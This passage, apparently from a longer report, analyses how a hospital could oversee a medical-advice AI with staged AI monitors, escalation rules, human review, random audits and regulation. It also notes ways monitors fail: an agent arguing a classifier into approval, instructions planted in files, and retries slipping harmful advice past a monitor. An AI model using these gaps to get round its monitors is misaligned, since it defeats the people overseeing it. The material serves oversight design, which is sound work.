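labels used without AI. When the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the answers it is judging, r² can't exceed one half. The AI can then at best halve the number of expert labels, however many verdicts it produces.

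The saving can be much smaller. The theorem applies here because the hospital's 90% monitor gives the right verdict on 95% of recommendations, while the adviser is right on 99%. Based on the monitor's hits, misses and false alarms, r is about 0.36 and r² is about 0.13, so the hospital could use about 870 expert labels instead of 1,000. With the monitor that shares most of the adviser's errors, it would need about 988.

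In the paper's experiments, the best possible saving in labels was usually less than half, and exceeded half only when strong models judged much weaker ones. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the adviser could at best cut the number of labels needed to a quarter. Larger savings are also possible when checking is much easier than doing the task, as when a monitor compares a dose with a patient's weight. The theorem limits only estimates of the adviser's overall quality made from random samples, not how well a monitor can flag individual cases.

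Having experts label 1,000 recommendations would cost the hospital $7,500 at 7.5 minutes each, or $109,000 at GDPval's 109 minutes each. The AI monitor reads a whole day's recommendations for $200. Only about ten of the 1,000 labelled recommendations would be harmful, which is too few to measure the monitor's hit rate well. The hospital would also have to pay for new labels whenever it changed the adviser or the monitor.

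## Dividing the work between people and AI

Having pharmacists read all 10,000 recommendations is expensive, and an AI monitor working alone may miss too much. A hospital can instead have the AI read them all and send a small share to pharmacists. Choosing that share is the hard part, because the pharmacists may not see any of the other recommendations.

### Filters in stages

In the usual design, a cheap filter checks every recommendation and flags any that might be harmful. A slower, more careful AI monitor then rechecks the flagged ones and clears those that seem sound. A person reviews the rest.

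Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives March 2026 figures for the two AI steps in the classifier that checks its coding agent's actions. Fixed rules let through actions that can do little lasting damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. Everything else goes to a language model, which first gives only a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model gets the same material again and must reason through the case before giving a final answer.

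| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful check can only clear flags, so it removes false alarms but never recovers anything the filter missed. The 17% is also a rough figure, since it represents about nine of the 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

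If the hospital group's monitor had the same error rates on medical advice, a day would look like this:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful recommendations flagged | 93 | 83 |
| Sound recommendations wrongly flagged | 842 | 40 |
| Flags for pharmacists to check | 935 | 123 |
| Precision | 10% | 68% |

The careful check spares the pharmacists 812 reviews a day, saving about $1,620 at $2 each, but it misses about ten harmful recommendations. That is a saving of roughly $156 for each one missed. If a missed harmful recommendation costs more than that on average, the pharmacists should read all of the fast filter's flags. If false alarms also delay treatment, at a cost of $50 per delay, the break-even figure rises to about $4,000. The comparison assumes that pharmacists would read 935 flags as carefully as 123, which is doubtful when nine out of ten are false.

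In Anthropic's product, most blocked actions never reach a person. The agent gets the reason for the refusal and tries again. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. A hospital could likewise return a recommendation to the adviser with the note "no recent kidney result", which would fix many omissions without taking up a pharmacist's time.

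But every retry gives bad advice another chance to pass. If the monitor independently missed each version 17% of the time, a harmful recommendation would have a 43% chance of getting through within three attempts. The real figure is probably lower, since a monitor that caught one version would tend to catch a similar one. A cautious hospital could still send the case to a pharmacist after the second refusal.

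### What to hide from the monitor

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by arguing that the user had implicitly approved. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

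When Anthropic tested other versions, adding the explanations and the outside material made the classifier worse at catching dangerous actions. Showing it only the actions led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The chosen version also has a drawback. If the agent tries to delete job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked that name up or invented it.

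A monitor of medical advice can't be this blind, because it needs the patient's record to notice the missing test. A reasonable compromise would be to show it the record and the bare recommendation (drug, dose and tests) but not the adviser's arguments. That should make the monitor less likely to adopt the adviser's viewpoint, as METR's AI analysts adopted the viewpoint of the agents they reviewed. But it would also hide any sign in the adviser's reasoning that an omission was deliberate. Anthropic regards checking actions and reading reasoning as complementary, so a hospital could give the reasoning to a separate monitor.

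In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic found no change to the prompt that fixed this without doing more harm than good, but the user could have settled the question in seconds. This is a good reason to ask patients and doctors directly what they want, even when the monitor is fairly sure of the answer.

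### Choosing what to escalate

The obvious rule is to escalate whenever the monitor is unsure. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turned this rule into a guarantee. Their AI judges choose the better of two AI-written texts, and a verdict counts only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold. The method sets the threshold so that

P(judge agrees with most people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α,

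where α is the rate of disagreement that the user will tolerate.

Setting the threshold requires a sample of cases that people have already judged. The method starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases that pass, calculates a plausible upper limit for the true disagreement rate, and stops before that limit exceeds α. Suppose the user will tolerate 10% disagreement and wants to be 90% sure of staying within it. If 200 cases pass and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them (6%), the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 16 disagreements (8%), the limit would be about 11%, which is too high.

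The guarantee still holds when the measure of confidence is poor, but more cases are left undecided. The judges overestimated how often people would agree with them. Jung and colleagues therefore asked each judge the same question several times, each time with examples of a different person's past choices, and used the average. For GPT-4 this halved the gap between stated confidence and actual agreement.

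They also saved money by starting with a cheap judge and passing its low-confidence cases to stronger ones. With a target of 90% agreement on summaries, the judges decided 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 never met it when it judged every case. The other 44% of cases stayed undecided, though current models would probably leave fewer. In a hospital, the undecided cases would go to pharmacists.

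When harm is rare, a monitor can meet the guarantee and still miss all of it. At the hospital group's base rate of 1%, a monitor that passed everything would agree with perfect experts 99% of the time, well above a 90% target. The hospital would need a separate guarantee for harmful recommendations. To be 90% sure that the monitor misses no more than 10% of them, it could test the monitor on 22 harmful recommendations and require it to catch every one. Experts would have to label about 2,200 recommendations to find those 22. The guarantee also covers only agreement with people, so meeting it wouldn't reveal a mistake that most pharmacists share.

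The decision to escalate should also depend on how much an error would cost, not just on the monitor's confidence. If a pharmacist's review costs $2 and catches half of the harmful recommendations, it is worth having whenever the chance of harm multiplied by the loss exceeds $4. For a drug where an error would cost $40,000, that means any chance of harm above 0.01%, so a monitor should escalate even when it is 99.9% sure the recommendation is safe. The threshold rises to 20% for a mild skin cream where an error would cost $20, so a monitor that is only 85% sure can let the recommendation pass.

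### Confident mistakes

People can't correct an AI's confident mistakes if they see only the cases it is unsure about. The best result for this kind of escalation comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study in which an AI checked 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common answer. When confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the majority verdict of human raters instead, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

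People saw 280 sentences and were right on 71.3% of them, while the AI was right on 60.5%. By these figures, the AI made about 236 errors in total, about 125 of them on sentences it was confident about, so more than half of its errors would never have reached a person. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to report the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should.

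Shi, Christ and colleagues tested the idea on a wider range of tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) and found almost no benefit. They used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, about topics such as deception, bias and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three human raters were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have been right 78.0% of the time.

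The actual rules fell far short of that. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, it did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than using only the people or only the AI, whichever was more accurate.

Differences between the two studies may explain this. Google DeepMind's AI did one narrow task and had a well-tested measure of confidence. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models find hard, and fitted one set of rules across very different tasks. A hospital that only checks doses might do as well as Google DeepMind did, but one that checks whole treatment plans should expect worse results.

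Escalating cases to a person when two AI monitors disagree has the same weakness, since it misses cases where both make the same mistake. In Shi and colleagues' data, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the errors of two models from different companies. A person is therefore a better source of disagreement than another model, but that person has to read the case, and escalation was supposed to avoid that expense.

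### How many cases a reviewer can handle

Escalating more cases can even let more harm through, if it tires the people who review them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a simple model of this. A reviewer catches every dangerous case up to a capacity C and then gets steadily worse:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of cases reviewed so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous case among the first 25. The chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th case and to 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

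Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. A language model and some fixed rules scored each action for risk, and the simulation escalated those that scored above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because the tired reviewer approved it.

| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when escalating everything |
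|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a simulation with no human reviewers, and it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Nobody has fitted the formula to data from real people. The percentages mean little, because two-thirds of the actions were dangerous and the simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's 1,053 testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start. The general pattern is more believable, since real people's attention does fade.

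The pattern also depends on the order of the cases. In this model a case can affect only later ones, so if the reviewer took the riskiest cases first, adding safer ones at the end could do no harm. A hospital could sort an overnight review this way, but not recommendations for patients who are waiting.

Hiring more reviewers would also help, since the model has only one. If a pharmacist could carefully check 25 flags a day, checking the fast filter's 935 flags would take 38 pharmacists, and checking the two-stage filter's 123 would take five. This reduction in staffing is probably the best argument for the careful AI check, even though it misses some harmful recommendations.

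### AI help for human reviewers

AI can also help people review the cases that reach them by finding evidence, pointing out possible flaws or proposing a verdict. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a reviewer who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it, which could remove the benefit of having a person review the case.

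*Human-AI Complementarity* compared groups of raters who saw different parts of the AI's work on the 280 sentences that the AI was least sure about. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence did better than unaided raters when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did better still when it was right (86%), but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, even though they had read several warnings that the AI could mislead them.

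Showing raters two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor hurt, and the researchers suspect that raters may have ignored them. Critiques of AI-written code have also had mixed results. The study cites OpenAI's CriticGPT, which outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

The combined accuracy of people and AI on all 1,918 sentences rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when the AI showed raters only evidence and the majority vote was used. Practice may explain some of the gain, because more experienced raters later reached 90.3% without help. By then, evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A hospital that tests a review tool on new staff may therefore need to test it again a year later.

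Shi and colleagues found that help from an AI can raise people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching its mistakes. In one arrangement, the AI split each question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Raters' accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions the AI got wrong. On one dataset the AI had filled in 96% of the parts, so raters were mostly reading its answers. In another arrangement, raters chose from three suggested answers in random order. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another.

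The closest task to checking advice was judging whether an AI agent's plans were safe. Unaided raters recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, while raters with help recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the kind of help. Raters weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gap. Still, a hospital should measure how its pharmacists do on cases where the AI is wrong, because average accuracy could hide worse performance on those cases.

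For the recommendation with the missing blood test, evidence-only help would show the pharmacist the guideline for the drug and the patient's latest kidney result, or note that there isn't one, but would leave out the monitor's opinion. That is difficult with flagged cases, because the flag itself reveals the monitor's opinion. Mixing some unflagged recommendations into the pharmacist's queue would partly solve this, and the hospital needs people to read some of those anyway.

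### Random audits of what passed

A hospital can estimate what the monitor missed by running a random audit, in which people check a sample of the recommendations that the monitor passed. Utah uses audits in a pilot where an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%.

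The hospital group's original monitor, with its 90% hit rate, passes 9,415 recommendations a day, of which ten are harmful. In a 10% audit, pharmacists would read about 940 of them and come across one harmful one. If they recognise half of those they read, they will find about 15 in 30 days. The total number of misses is then

misses = harmful recommendations found ÷ (share audited × auditors' hit rate),

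or 15 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 300. In the same period the monitor caught 2,700, so its estimated hit rate is 2,700 out of 3,000, or 90%. With only 15 finds to go on, the true rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 94%. A hospital that assumed its auditors caught everything would count only 150 misses and put the hit rate at 95%.

At $2 a review, this audit would cost about $1,900 a day, more than the $1,370 for the monitor and the checks on its flags. A 1% audit would cost $190 a day but take ten months to find 15 harmful recommendations. The hospital could get more from the same money by auditing some kinds of advice more than others, for example by reviewing half of all chemotherapy advice and 1% of advice on skin creams. It would then calculate each group's misses using that group's audit rate.

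If auditors check n of the recommendations the monitor passes and find none harmful, the true rate of harm among them could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence). After 3,000 such checks, this upper limit is 0.1%, or about nine harmful recommendations a day, close to the ten that this monitor actually misses. The limit would be twice as high if the auditors recognised only half of the harmful recommendations.

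Random audits are the most practical way to check the AI monitor. Because the cases are chosen at random, they can include mistakes that escalation rules tend to miss, both those the monitor made confidently and those it shares with the adviser. As with Armstrong's oracle, the hospital should choose the cases only after the adviser and the monitor have finished.

Somebody also has to check the auditors. A second pharmacist could reread a tenth of their cases without seeing the original verdicts, and planting errors among the cases could show what share the auditors catch. Each further layer of checking is much smaller than the last (940 cases, then 94, then nine), so the added cost soon becomes trivial. Mistakes that the AI systems and all the pharmacists have in common would remain, and only evidence from outside the process, such as patients' later kidney results, is likely to reveal them.

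An audit usually finds the missing blood test after the patient has gone home. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which can stop a single harmful output, from systemic oversight, which looks at many outputs and leads to changes in the system. Audits are mostly systemic. They can protect later patients by showing the hospital that its monitor overlooks kidney tests, but the hospital still needs a real-time check for advice that could kill someone that day.

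### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the 2026 amendments, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially with systems that give recommendations for people to act on.

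The article requires oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but doesn't require a person to check every output. A hospital that used AI filters and sent a small share of cases to pharmacists could therefore probably comply. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

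None of this applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by Annex I, which deals with regulated products. A hospital's advisory AI would probably come under the later date if it counts as a medical device. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

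It is also unclear how regulators will test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A regulator using a checklist could confirm that pharmacists have an override button and a course on automation bias without finding out that they miss half of the harmful recommendations.

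*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the companies that supply AI systems and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This criticism seems right for a hospital. The supplier can warn pharmacists about automation bias, but the evidence that warnings and training help is weak, and it is the hospital that decides whether pharmacists have two minutes or ten for each case.

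### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has allowed some companies to reduce human review in stages. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

| Patients | What physicians do |
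|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before it goes out |
| Up to the 500th | Review every decision afterwards |
| After that | Check a weekly sample |

In the first stage, the AI advises and a physician decides. From the second stage on, the AI decides, and people can discover a mistake only after the patient has the prescription.

Loosening review as evidence builds up makes sense, but 100 patients provide little evidence about rare harm. If 1% of the AI's prescriptions were harmful, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 included none. The chance would be 8% for the 250 renewals in Doctronic's pilot and under 1% for 500 patients. A clean record would be even more likely if physicians missed some of the harmful prescriptions. Choosing acne limits the damage because a bad cream rarely does serious harm, but the same thresholds would be much too low for chemotherapy.

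In a letter objecting to the renewal pilot, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and recommended suspending the program immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This was a good answer to the immediate danger, but it didn't address the board's concern about what would happen once that review ended.

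The Utah Department of Commerce's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also makes Nolla Health "fully responsible" for monitoring its service. The company can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause, so it has a financial reason to keep checking even after the required reviews become less frequent.

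### Who answers for a mistake

One argument for keeping people in every decision is that only people can be held responsible. A pharmacist can lose their licence and can explain to a patient's family what went wrong, but an AI monitor can't do either in any meaningful sense. This argument would still apply if an AI monitor were better at catching errors than every pharmacist.

The usual reply, in line with the warning from Gaube and colleagues, is that a nominal reviewer takes the blame without control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", because the person protects the system by absorbing the blame for a failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A pharmacist who reads 200 recommendations a day and catches half of the harmful ones will let a harmful one through almost every day without being unusually careless. Blaming the pharmacist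 each time wouldn't protect the next patient.

The reply weakens the case for holding the last person to click "approve" responsible, but it doesn't refute the claim that somebody should answer for a harmful recommendation. With the two-stage filter, the hospital group's pharmacists would see 123 of the day's 10,000 recommendations, and 17 harmful ones would pass without a pharmacist seeing them. The people with control over those 17 are the managers who chose the filter and its threshold, and the companies that built the adviser and the monitor. A pharmacist can fairly answer for a flagged case if they had the patient's record, enough time to read it, and the power to hold the prescription.
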